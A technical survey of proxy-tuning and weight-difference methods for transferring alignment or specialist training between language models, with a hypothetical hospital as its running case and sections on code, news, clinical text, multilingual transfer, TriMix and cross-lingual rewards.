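Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, subtracted the weights of Llama 3's base model from those of its instruction-tuned version. They added the difference to the base model of Llama 3.1, a later release of the same size with more training data. At 70B, this raised the score on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey instructions such as a minimum length, from 66.2 to 83.9, and the score on GSM8K from 1.3 to 92.3. Across twelve benchmarks, the combined model scored about 95% as high as Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1.

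The alignment clearly transferred, but the newer base model's contribution is much less clear. The combined 70B model averages 75.9 over the twelve benchmarks, while the older instruction-tuned Llama 3 averages 76.2. At 8B the combined model is ahead, but only by 59.9 to 58.9. These general benchmarks don't isolate knowledge that Llama 3.1 has and Llama 3 lacks, so they can't show whether that knowledge survived. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning had changed the weights of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in similar directions, which they attribute to shared tuning data. That is mildly encouraging for reusing an old alignment shift on a newer base model. They recommend the same addition after continued pretraining on a specialty, which would be the hospital's case if the two general models were as large as the target.

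In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, researchers at Samsung continued training the Llama 3 8B base model on up to a billion tokens of news published between December 2023 and September 2024, then added the weight difference between the original Llama 3 instruct and base models.

| Llama 3 8B | Instructions followed (IFEval) | GSM8K, any format | GSM8K, set format |
|---|---|---|---|
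| Base | 19.1 | 49.6 | 49.2 |
| Base after a billion tokens of news | 20.1 | 47.1 | 39.0 |
| The same, with alignment added | 57.8 | 73.2 | 49.5 |
| Original instruction-tuned model | 53.4 | 75.1 | 75.0 |

Adding the difference to the untouched base model would give back the original instruction-tuned model, so the last row shows the same method without drift. The drifted model followed instructions slightly better and solved nearly as many problems, but it scored 25 points lower when an answer also had to match the format of the solved examples in the prompt. News training had already lowered the base model's score on that measure by ten points, and adding alignment did not restore it. The hypothetical medical target that keeps starting abstracts has much the same problem. In the news experiment, the loss was about as large after 100 million tokens as after a billion, so even light drift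 can cause it.

None of these tests asked about events in the news articles, so they don't show whether the model kept what it had learned from the articles. The transfer also nearly failed on smaller models. Adding Qwen 2.5's alignment to the 1.5B Qwen 2 base raised its average only from 48.1 to 48.5, compared with 49.7 for Qwen 2's own instruction-tuned version. Doll and colleagues score knowledge and response quality separately, as a direct test should, but they too combine the weights of equal-sized models.

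### Code

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran the first large experiment in the opposite direction, steering the general 13B and 70B Llama 2 base models with CodeLlama-7B-Python and Llama-2-7B. Meta had made CodeLlama-7B-Python by training Llama-2-7B further on general code and then on Python. None of these models had chat alignment.

The code evaluation used CodexEval, a set of 164 problems that each require writing a short Python function from a description, and 200 data-science problems from DS-1000. The score, pass@10, estimates how often at least one of ten sampled programs passes the tests.

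| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, general base | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2-13B with the code shift | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| Llama-2-70B, general base | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| Llama-2-70B with the code shift | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| CodeLlama-70B-Python | 89.2 | 67.6 |

The shift improved both general models on both tests. On CodexEval it closed 71% of the gap to direct code training at 13B, but only 32% at 70B. On DS-1000 it closed 54% and 28%. The general chat pair closed 88% of the gap at 70B on tests of chat behavior. Only one of the four combinations beat the small 7B specialist alone, and its 1.8-point lead could easily be chance on a test of 164 problems.

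In the regrouped sum, the small code model gains only the difference between the large and small general models, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this adds little once a model has specialized. But size helps a great deal when the large model is itself trained on code, as the general 70B model was not. CodeLlama-70B-Python scores 20 points higher than the 7B version on CodexEval.

If anything, the disappointing results on code favor keeping the specialist knowledge in the large model. Meditron-70B has had the specialist training, so those results are no reason to expect it to add little to a small chat model. It could still add little, though, since Llemma-34B added nothing to a small general model on word problems.

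### Recent news

Liu and colleagues also tried to update GPT-3.5, whose reported training data ends in September 2021. They tested it on RealtimeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from news sites, using questions from June 2022 to December 2023. To make the small specialist, they searched Google for ten articles on each test question and trained Llama-2-7B further on them. They call this model an "oracle" because its training text was chosen to match the test questions. A hospital or newspaper that trained on a broad collection of recent text would probably see a smaller benefit.

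Training on the articles raised the 7B model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the difference between the tuned and original 7B models to GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers. This gain is statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but only about a quarter of the small model's. It shows that the difference between two models can improve a target much stronger than either.

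GPT-3.5's interface couldn't continue a partly written response, so the experiment changed only the scores of four answer letters. In a full answer, an early error can affect every later token, a risk the experiment didn't test. It also didn't measure whether GPT-3.5 remained a good assistant.

### Clinical text

An early medical experiment had a result much like the one on code. In *Apollo*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen-1.8B on medical text and instructions in six languages, then applied its shift to the general Qwen-7B. The large model never has to train on private medical text, which is an advantage for hospitals. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose in four languages, with the largest gain in French, from 37.7% to 43.3%. It did not change in Hindi, and it fell in English from 41.7% to 39.8%. The six resulting scores average 39.3%, not the 40.8% the paper reports, so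 the overall gain was about 1.5 points. The small medical model alone averages 41.5%, and in Chinese it scored 62.9%, compared with 51.4% for the combination.

In January 2026, Ronaghi and colleagues developed a more elaborate version called Cross-Architecture Proxy Tuning (CAPT). It uses a clinical model, MeLLaMA-13B-chat, to steer Qwen3-30B, a newer general model that already follows instructions. Other researchers had made MeLLaMA-13B-chat by further pretraining Llama-2-13B on 129 billion tokens, using 160 A100 processors, and then instruction-tuning it for clinical tasks.

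At each step, CAPT takes Qwen3's 20 most probable tokens. It converts each candidate $i$ to text, splits the text with Llama 2's tokenizer, and keeps the first piece that isn't a space, $f(i)$. It then scores the candidate as

$$
s(i) = \log p_{\text{new}}(i) + \alpha\,\big[\log p_{\text{clin}}(f(i)) - \log p_{\text{old}}(f(i))\big]
$$

and picks the highest. Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is Qwen3, $p_{\text{clin}}$ the clinical model and $p_{\text{old}}$ the Llama 2 base model. This solves the problem of different vocabularies, but only approximately. If two drug names begin with the same piece in Llama 2's vocabulary, they receive the same correction, even if the clinical model strongly prefers one of them. The strength $\alpha$ was 1, which gave the best results of the three values tried on validation data. Since 1 was also the highest of the three, a greater strength might have done better.

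The researchers tested CAPT on six clinical tasks. Three are classification tasks with 200 examples each, for which the table gives accuracy and macro-F1 (an average in which rare labels count as much as common ones). The other three are text generation tasks with 100 examples each, for which the table gives a score out of five from a jury of language models and the percentage of outputs that another model judged free of risk.

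| Task | Clinical model alone | Qwen3-30B alone | CAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement follows from a clinical note | 0.539, 0.535 | 0.858, 0.850 | 0.886, 0.885 |
| Medical specialty of a transcript | 0.080, 0.210 | 0.140, 0.350 | 0.135, 0.320 |
| Follow-up actions in a discharge summary | 0.192, 0.785 | 0.240, 0.540 | 0.224, 0.580 |
| Treatment plan after a procedure | 1.99, 45.8% | 3.83, 63.3% | 3.88, 70.8% |
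| Conclusion of a radiology report | 3.38, 35.0% | 4.39, 65.0% | 4.41, 56.7% |
| Summary of a hospital stay | 2.91, 14.1% | 3.93, 30.0% | 3.97, 31.0% |

Ronaghi and colleagues report that CAPT improved on UniTE, which averages the predictions of Qwen3 and the clinical model, by an average of 17.6%, and on ordinary proxy-tuning by 41.4%. These comparisons greatly overstate CAPT's benefit because both baselines are weak. Ordinary proxy-tuning requires a shared vocabulary, so they applied it to Llama-2-70B-chat, a far weaker model than Qwen3. UniTE usually did worse than Qwen3 alone. Both figures were calculated by averaging each of the four measures over its three tasks and then averaging the relative gains. By the same calculation, CAPT is only about 1% ahead of Qwen3-30B alone. CAPT beat Qwen3 on eight of the twelve scores, but its share of risk-free radiology conclusions was eight points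 lower. The samples are too small for either that loss or the similar gain on treatment plans to mean much.

The analysis of individual tokens shows more about what a shift changes. Ronaghi and colleagues sorted 280 common tokens from the treatment plans into categories and averaged the clinical pair's shift in each. The shift favored words for clinical decisions and documentation, such as "monitor", "assess" and "likely". It worked against formatting marks and word fragments, where Qwen3's preferences prevailed. The average was near zero for diagnoses and core medical terms. They conclude that CAPT mainly changes how Qwen3 expresses medical knowledge it already has.

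An average near zero can hide large shifts in opposite directions, so it doesn't establish that a shift leaves facts unchanged. In the earlier example with two medical terms, shifts of −0.5 and +0.5 average to zero but still make the wrong term more likely. Some medical content in the plans did change. In one plan, Qwen3 was about to recommend early walking to reduce the risk of infection, and CAPT changed "infection" to "thromboembolism" (a travelling blood clot), which is correct.

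Two physicians reviewed five plans and found many such improvements, but the plans came with each token's shift marked, so the physicians knew which words the clinical model had favored. They also found errors that CAPT had left in place or introduced. One plan advised a barium study for a suspected tear in the esophagus, where a water-soluble contrast agent is the right choice. Another suggested an epidural for a heart patient on blood thinners, which the physicians called generally unsafe.

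### What the reversed experiments can show

In all these logit experiments, the small model supplies specialist skill, but the hospital needs it to supply behavior. The earlier notation can show how closely the two problems are related. The first digit is 1 if a model has had domain training, and the second is 1 if it has had alignment training. Uppercase $S$ stands for the large model's logits, and lowercase $s$ for the small models' logits.

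| Case | Large model | Shift from the small pair |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | $S_{10}$, medical base | $s_{01}-s_{00}$, alignment |
| Code | $S_{00}$, general base | $s_{10}-s_{00}$, domain training |
| News | $S_{01}$, aligned general model | $s_{10}-s_{00}$, domain training |
| CAPT | $S_{01}$, aligned general model | $s_{11}-s_{00}$, both |

If all the models were the same size, the hospital's problem and the news experiment would both use the sum $s_{10}+s_{01}-s_{00}$. Adding alignment to a specialist would then give exactly the same predictions as adding the specialist training to an aligned model, with the same interaction error $E$. The news experiment is therefore closer to the hospital's problem than it looks, and its small gain is weak evidence that the two changes can be added. The code experiment has no chat alignment in the sum, so it can't show whether alignment and drift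 are compatible. In CAPT, the shift contains instruction tuning as well as clinical training, and the target had already been instruction-tuned, so it is hard to tell which part of the shift helped.

With real models, results depend mainly on which change comes from the large model. A small model seems better at passing on behavior than specialist skill. With a 70B target, Liu and colleagues' chat pair closed 97% of the gap on open-ended instructions, while their code pair closed about 30% on programming. This comparison favors the hospital's arrangement, although the chat result came from a target without drift. Chat behavior may transfer better because it depends on fewer token choices. In a 13B general model, the chat shift changed the top-ranked token at only 17.3% of positions on open-ended instructions, most often near the start. Liu and colleagues give no such figure for code. They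 also found that shifting only the first few tokens had limited effect, because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition. Meditron-70B is also a raw base model, so it would probably need guidance for more than the six tokens AlignBeam normally uses.

CAPT's ability to combine models from different generations should also hold for a hospital aligning its own large medical model. A Llama 2 pair steered Qwen3 as it generated long clinical texts without making them incoherent, so the hospital need not rule out a pair because it is older than the target model or has a different vocabulary. The hospital's gains could be larger than CAPT's modest ones, because its large model would not depend on a small one for medical knowledge.

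No target in these experiments was a specialist, so they don't measure how well a specialist target keeps its knowledge. They do show that applying a small pair's shift can lower the target's accuracy, even when the small tuned model is better at the task. On the English exam questions, the small medical model scored 45.4% by itself and Qwen-7B scored 41.7%, but the combination scored lower than either. A general chat pair would also lack the medical training that this pair had.

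CAPT's limit of 20 candidates would be a bigger problem for the hospital than it was for Qwen3. Qwen3 can already answer questions, so its top 20 nearly always include a suitable next word. A drifted base model might rank the first word of a proper answer below the top 20, and then CAPT couldn't select it at any strength. Proxy-tuning over the full vocabulary doesn't have this limit. When Liu and colleagues tuned a small model on word problems whose solutions end with four hash marks and the answer, over 99.7% of the large models' responses adopted that unusual format. A hospital using CAPT on Meditron-70B could add the small chat model's top candidates to the list.

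## Evidence from other languages

Suppose the hospital is in Chennai, its large model is Llama-2-70B further trained on Tamil text, and its only small aligned model is Llama-2-7B-chat, which was tuned mainly in English. The shift may make the large model favor English, the small models may handle Tamil questions too poorly for the difference between them to be useful, and the large model may have added Tamil tokens for which the small models have no logits. No published experiment appears to apply a general pair's shift to a large language-adapted base model, so the evidence on each risk comes from related cases.

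### The pull towards English

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for language confusion, a fault in which a model answers in a language the user did not want. They gave models everyday requests in 15 languages and ran a language identifier over each line of the response. A response passes only if every line is in the user's language. The table gives pass rates, and the average covers Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

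| Model | Average | Arabic | Hindi | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 98.5 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 6.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 94.7 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruct | 12.1 | 21.7 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| Command R, base | 85.9 | 94.9 | 81.0 | 94.2 |
| Command R, instruct | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A model that follows a Hindi question with more Hindi questions also passes, so the base models' high scores don't show that they answered the requests. But chat tuning clearly made Llama 2 respond in English instead of Hindi almost every time. The effect was weaker in European languages, where the chat model passed 95.7% of the time in Spanish and 59.0% in German.

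Proxy-tuning cancels only what the two small models have in common, so this preference for English would remain in the shift. If we treat the pass rates as the probabilities of starting in each language, Llama 2's tuning multiplied the odds of English by about 1,000. After such a shift, a target model that began 99.9% of its responses in Tamil would begin about half of them in English. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the pass rates describe whole responses from 70B models. Still, a response that starts in English will probably continue in English, because all three models predict each token from the text so far.

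The pull toward English depends on how the small model was tuned for chat. Marchisio and colleagues tuned the Command R base model in several ways. Its average pass rate across languages was 86.2% before tuning, 77.8% after supervised tuning in English, and 74.3% after further preference training in English. When 10% of the supervised data was in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%. They suggest that English-only data also explains Llama's failure, but Command R lost only 8 to 12 points while Llama 2 lost over 90, so something else must have contributed, perhaps weaker multilingual pretraining.

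*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found the same contrast in models of the size a team would use for a small pair. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B often switched to English, while both a version with multilingual instruction tuning and the later Llama-3.1-8B almost never did. A Llama 3.1 pair would therefore be much safer than one from Llama 2 or Llama 3, although its vocabulary differs from a Llama 2 target's.

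Naming the output language in the prompt is a simpler remedy, but it worked poorly for the Llama 2 chat model. On a separate set of English requests that named the language, the model passed 12.4% of the time in Arabic and 21.2% in Hindi. Prompting the untuned Command R base model with five solved examples in other languages worked better, with a pass rate of 99.0%, so the hospital should try this on its Tamil model before adding any shift.

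Guiding only some tokens might not avoid the pull toward English either. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese responses from Command R and found nine points where it switched to English. The model was much less certain at those points, with an average entropy of 1.23 against 0.36 elsewhere. Nudging takes tokens from the guidance model when the target model is uncertain, so it could rely on an English-centered guide where a switch of language is most likely. Nine switches in one model's output are weak evidence, but a team could easily check for the problem.

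In *The Power of Question Alignment in Multilingual Reasoning*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used proxy-tuning across languages, though their target models were general-purpose. They trained small Llama 2 models to translate math questions into English, then to solve 395,000 English problems. They added the resulting shift to Llama-2-70B and tested the combined system on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in ten languages.

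| System | Nine other languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned 7B model alone | 47.6 | 68.0 |
| Tuned 13B model alone | 55.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-2-70B with 7B pair | 55.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-2-70B with 13B pair | 60.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama-2-70B, directly tuned | 61.5 | 76.0 |

The 13B pair's shift came close to direct tuning, which took 15 days on eight A100 processors. However, only the last number in a response is scored, so a solution in English counts. The tuned 7B model answered non-English questions in the same language only 0.4% of the time. Zhu and colleagues could raise that to about 48% by adding translation out of English to the training, but accuracy fell, so they kept the version that answers in English. They don't report the output language of the combined 70B system, which was presumably English too. Training on English solutions evidently helped with questions in other languages,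 but a patient who reads only Tamil could not have read the answers.

### Small models that barely read the language

Even a pair that isn't biased toward English must be able to process questions in the target language. In *Efficient Low-Resource Language Adaptation via Multi-Source Dynamic Logit Fusion*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-2-7B on reading comprehension and topic classification in four Indian languages, where guessing would score about 20%. The model scored 26.4% in Tamil, 21.8% in Telugu and 19.3% in Odia. A version with continued pretraining in these languages scored 41.1%, 44.5% and 36.3%, respectively.

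When neither small model can read a question in Tamil, the difference between them can't depend much on its meaning. The difference may still contain general chat habits, such as starting and ending an answer, but any part that depends on the request, such as giving three items when the user asked for three, is probably close to noise. A pair trained on Tamil would read the question far better. This is a strong reason to prefer a matched pair here, perhaps stronger than in medicine, where a general model can at least read the text.

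A model sold as multilingual can still perform poorly in some languages. *Left Behind* (2026) reports that Aya Expanse, a multilingual assistant, scored 82.3% in English but 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. It often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh, and its Mongolian was garbled. The English-first models in the same test scored between 86.7% and 92.2% in all conditions, so a team has to test the specific model in the language it will be used for.

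Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that the usual measures confuse a model's ability to transfer skills between languages with its accuracy in the source language. They compared twenty models on three benchmarks using a measure that separates the two, and concluded that transfer in small models "is not broken". A small model's poor score in Tamil may therefore partly reflect poor general ability rather than only poor transfer. This is more encouraging for a team with an easy task than for one with a hard task, because the shift still comes from a model that gets many Tamil questions wrong.

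### New tokens without a shift

Developers who adapt a model to a new script often enlarge its vocabulary. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers train a separate tokenizer on text in the new language and take its most frequent tokens that the model lacks, 10,000 by default. For each token, they add a row to the model's input and output matrices, initialized to the average of the rows for the pieces that the old tokenizer would have used. They then continue pretraining the model. The larger vocabulary makes the model faster, because Amharic text needs about 3.5 times as many steps with Qwen2.5's standard vocabulary.

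The small pair has no logits for the new tokens. If a team gives these tokens a shift of zero, it should compute the shifts for the old tokens by subtracting log-probabilities instead of logits. Logits have no fixed zero point, so adding 2 to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. Such a constant cancels when every token receives a shift, but when the new tokens receive none, it makes every old token 7.4 times more likely relative to every new one.

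A zero shift still favors English. The words that open an English answer are in the old vocabulary, so tuning can raise them, while a new token that opens a Tamil answer stays where it was. It would be better to split each new token $v$ into its old pieces $u_1,\dots,u_k$ and add up their shifts:

$$
\delta(v)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{p_A(u_j\mid x,u_{<j})}{p_B(u_j\mid x,u_{<j})}.
$$

This takes extra passes of the small models for every candidate, so a team would probably do it only for the target's most likely tokens. CAPT, the clinical method from the previous section, avoids those passes by scoring only the first piece. That could be useless in Tamil. Every Tamil character begins with the same byte in UTF-8, so if the old tokenizer breaks words into bytes, all Tamil words receive the same shift.

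*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* converts all the models' predictions to bytes, which would avoid the mismatch in principle, but its proxy-tuning target was a general Llama 3.1 model. If the team has a chat model of the target's size, it could instead add alignment as weights, known in this literature as adding a "chat vector". Yamaguchi and colleagues adapt the chat model directly, then merge the result with the original and copy back the weights of the tokens that mark conversation turns, since training on plain text may damage them. A target adapted from a base model may never have learned to use those markers, so its prompt format needs testing too.

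### TriMix

Zhang, Lin and colleagues have done the most detailed study of logit arithmetic for language adaptation. Their method, TriMix, addresses the reverse of the Chennai hospital's problem. They assume that a team can afford continued pretraining only on a small model, so the small model supplies the language skills and a large general model supplies the instruction tuning.

TriMix starts from the small base model and adds three differences. In the earlier notation, with the first digit now marking language training instead of domain training, the sum is

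$$
L = s_{00} + w_T\,(S_{01}-S_{00}) + w_L\,(s_{10}-s_{00}) + w_S\,(S_{00}-s_{00}).
$$

The weight $w_T$ controls what instruction tuning taught the large model, $w_L$ controls what language training taught the small one, and $w_S$ controls the benefit of size. Setting $w_S = w_T$ removes the large base model from the sum, which saves memory:

$$
L = w_T\,S_{01} + w_L\,s_{10} + (1-w_T-w_L)\,s_{00}.
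$$

Ordinary proxy-tuning is the case where both weights are 1. TriMix tries six values from 0.1 to 1.0 for each weight and keeps the pair that gives the prompt the lowest perplexity, meaning that the combined model assigns the text the highest probability. It chooses the weights for each task from 50 examples and doesn't need their correct answers.

The experiments covered Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh, Mongolian, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Bengali, with models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Not every family was tested on every language. The table gives average scores, which are comparable within a row but not always between families.

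| Adapted small model and large instruct model | Small alone | Large alone | Proxy-tuning | TriMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 33.6 | 23.2 | 31.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 3B | 30.7 | 24.8 | 28.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | 30.7 | 30.6 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 14B | 30.7 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 44.3 | 48.0 |

In every row, proxy-tuning scored lower than the better of the two models it combined, while TriMix scored higher than both. On Llama 3.2, TriMix beat the best single model by a relative 8.7%. The gains were uneven. In Tamil, the Llama 2 combination scored 46.1, against 41.1 for the small adapted model and 25.7 for the large one. In Mongolian, it scored 13.8, below the large model's 16.4. With the smallest Qwen2.5 pair, TriMix scored only 0.2 points higher than merging the weights of an adapted and an instruction-tuned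 1.5B model, which takes much less compute.

Zhang and colleagues blame proxy-tuning's failure on the large model, whose poor command of the language overwhelms what the small model knows. The scores by type of task support this for the 3B model but suggest something else for the larger ones. These are the results with Qwen2.5-14B:

| System | Multiple choice | Output in English | Output in the minority language |
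|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B alone | 57.1 | 21.0 | 13.8 |
| With proxy-tuning | 57.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 |
| With TriMix | 59.5 | 20.5 | 16.8 |

Proxy-tuning improved the output in Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian, and all of its loss came from translation into English and math with English reasoning, which both require English. The 7B model shows the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that the language shift also pushed the model away from English on tasks that required it. If so, an English chat pair could push a Tamil target toward English, raising its multiple-choice scores while making its written Tamil worse.

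### Why the small model got more weight

For the Qwen2.5 pair of 1.5B and 3B, the researchers also searched a grid of weights for the best score on each task. The best weights averaged 0.33 for the large instruct model and 0.74 for the small adapted one, while the perplexity rule gave 0.11 and 0.91. Because the search used the test scores to pick the weights, its average score of 33.6 is an upper bound that a team could not expect to reach.

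At the best setting, the small base model's weight is $1-0.33-0.74=-0.07$, compared with −1 in proxy-tuning, so on average TriMix subtracts almost nothing. It is close to a weighted average of the other two models' logits, which makes it more like BlendIn's mixing of predictions than like proxy-tuning. The weights may differ for stronger large models, such as Gemma 3 12B, which scored well above its small partner.

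The researchers tested the combination of the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models on Kazakh tasks, removing each difference in turn to see which mattered most. The full method scored 38.1. The score fell by 0.9 points without the task difference, 4.2 without the size difference, and 7.6 without the language difference.

Alignment may add more than this result suggests. The prompts contained solved examples, which show a model what form the answer should take, and most of the tasks had a short or fixed format. Instruction tuning would probably matter more for open-ended requests without examples. The result also comes from only one language and one pair of model sizes.

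Zhang and colleagues explain the weights by how far each model had moved from the common base. They measured the KL divergence between each model's and Qwen2.5-1.5B's predictions for the first token of a response. For comparison, they did the same on programming problems with a 1.5B model trained on code.

| Test | 3B instruct model | 1.5B specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.140 | 0.142 |
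| Tibetan | 1.387 | 0.972 |
| Uyghur | 2.124 | 1.080 |
| Kazakh | 2.233 | 1.077 |
| Mongolian | 1.859 | 1.823 |

For code, the two changes are about equal in size, which they say is why equal weights worked for Liu and colleagues. The code model had been trained on more than 5 trillion tokens of code, while language adaptation typically uses less than a billion tokens. In all four languages, the instruct model had changed more than the language-adapted model, though only slightly more in Mongolian. They argue that equal weights therefore let the instruct model dominate, and they propose giving more weight to whichever model has changed less.

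The individual scores only partly fit this idea. In Mongolian, the divergences are nearly equal, and proxy-tuning and TriMix scored almost the same with the 3B model (21.2 and 21.1). The divergences are most unequal in Kazakh, where TriMix led by 7.0 points, but they are nearly as unequal in Uyghur, where it led by only 1.4. Two models that both perform badly in Uyghur may also diverge simply because their predictions are poor, without either having learned anything useful. And since the 3B model differs from the 1.5B base in size as well as tuning, the figures don't show how much tuning alone changed its predictions.

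### A large model that already has the language

TriMix's version of proxy-tuning uses $S_{01}+s_{10}-s_{00}$, while the Chennai hospital would use $S_{10}+\alpha(s_{01}-s_{00})$. In TriMix, the large model is weak in the language, and giving it full weight brings that weakness into every token. The hospital's large model has learned Tamil, so it has both size and language skill. Proxy-tuning's failure in the TriMix experiments therefore doesn't mean it would fail in Chennai.

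The experiments cast doubt on a default strength of 1. If English tuning moves the small model much further than Tamil training moved the target, a full-strength shift could override the Tamil training. A team might start at 0.3 or 0.5 and increase the strength until the target answers requests properly, checking the output language at each step. This suggestion is an inference from experiments in the opposite direction, and strong drift could instead require a strength above 1, as in the made-up drug question.

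The perplexity rule would be a poor way to choose that strength. It favors settings that make the prompt easier to predict, but chat tuning trains a model to answer prompts rather than predict them. Even in TriMix, the rule gave the instruction-tuned model only a third of the weight that worked best. For the hospital's sum, it would probably choose a strength near zero, leaving the target almost unchanged.

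Vocabulary is also an open problem for TriMix. Its models used largely compatible tokenizers, and Zhang and colleagues leave expanded vocabularies to future work. They suspect that poor tokenization explains some of the weak results in Tibetan, which Qwen2.5's tokenizer handles about a tenth as efficiently as English.

### Apollo's six languages

The medical experiment with Wang and colleagues' small Apollo model covers the same problem in more widely spoken languages. They added the shift from a six-language model to Qwen-7B, and they also trained versions on one language at a time, which shows how far training in English alone carried over to the other languages.

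| Exam language | Small model before training | After English only | After six languages | Qwen-7B | Qwen-7B with six-language shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.9 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 39.8 |
| Chinese | 40.1 | 45.3 | 62.9 | 49.5 | 51.4 |
| French | 22.1 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 37.7 | 43.3 |
| Spanish | 27.4 | 31.8 | 42.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 23.7 | 22.6 | 34.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| Hindi | 8.8 | 8.7 | 25.6 | 24.9 | 24.9 |

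English training helped the small model in Chinese, French and Spanish, but not in Arabic or Hindi. Training on another single language could greatly lower scores. The Hindi-only version fell to 3.5% in Chinese and 1.0% in Arabic, far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. A change learned in one language can evidently improve the form of answers in some languages and badly damage it in others.

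In French and Spanish, Qwen-7B with the six-language shift scored higher than either model alone. (The paper gives the Spanish gain as 1.5 points, but its scores show 1.9.) The size of the small model's improvement didn't predict the large model's. Chinese scores rose by 22.9 points in the small model and 1.9 in the large one, while French scores rose by 15.9 and 5.6.

The Hindi result fits the concern about small models that can't read the language. Training raised the small model's score from 8.8% to 25.6%, which is about the level of guessing, so it had probably learned to give a valid answer but not a correct one. Qwen-7B was already at that level and gained nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the English loss occurred because the shift raised the second-best option too much, but they didn't test this. All the questions were multiple choice with three solved examples, so the experiment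 didn't test written answers in any of the languages. The target was a general model, and the shift included medical training as well as instructions.

### Ranking answers with a reward learned in English

Using the small pair as a judge avoids some of these problems, because the target model writes the Tamil and the small models only score it. There is fairly good evidence that a reward learned in English can rank answers in other major languages.

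Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, started with a Llama-3-8B model that had been given supervised tuning and then preference training on English data. The preference training alone raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 6.3% to 17.4% in English, from 3.3% to 13.8% in Russian and from 2.6% to 11.9% in German. This is some of the clearest evidence that a change learned in English can help in other languages, although the change was made by training one general model directly, not by adding a shift from another model.

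They then used the model and its version before preference training to compute an implicit reward. They translated 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and the model wrote ten responses to each prompt in each language. To score a response $y$, they paired it with the English prompt $x^{\text{en}}$, preceded by an instruction to answer in the language concerned:

$$
R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid \text{instruction}+x^{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid \text{instruction}+x^{\text{en}})}-\lambda|y|.
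$$

The last term penalizes length. For each prompt, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair, trained the model on these pairs, and repeated the process once.

With an English prompt, the reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences on 61% to 69% of 100 pairs per language in the four other languages, compared with 71% in English. With the prompt in the original language, agreement fell to 54% to 57%, not much better than chance. Translating the responses into English lowered it to 46% to 48%. Each pair consisted of the extremes of ten responses, so agreement on closer pairs would probably be lower.

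Training on this noisy signal still raised the average win rate over the five languages from 13.7% to 26.4%. Responses also grew by a third, and the length-corrected win rate rose less, from 12.3% to 18.2%. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test stayed level (53.5% before and 53.6% after), which is encouraging for a team that wants to preserve the target model's knowledge. In a separate run with less-resourced languages, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

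The hospital could borrow the idea by giving the small pair an English version of each prompt and the target the Tamil version. It could try the same in proxy-tuning, since the three models need to share the response so far but not the prompt. The experiment by Yang and colleagues doesn't show that either would work, because the same 8B model generated the responses and supplied the reward. In Chennai, a 7B pair would have to evaluate Tamil from a larger model trained on far more of the language.

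Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, show how weak a model's preferences can become in less-resourced languages. They took 100 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, translated them, and measured how much more probable the model found the safe one. Their measure, the reward gap, is

$$
\mathrm{RG}=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x),
$$

where $y_w$ is the safe response and $y_l$ the unsafe one. This uses the aligned model's probabilities alone, with no reference model, so it isn't the implicit reward of a small pair. The table sets the gap beside the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

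| Model | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reward gap | 1.58 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful requests | 9% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, reward gap | 2.32 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
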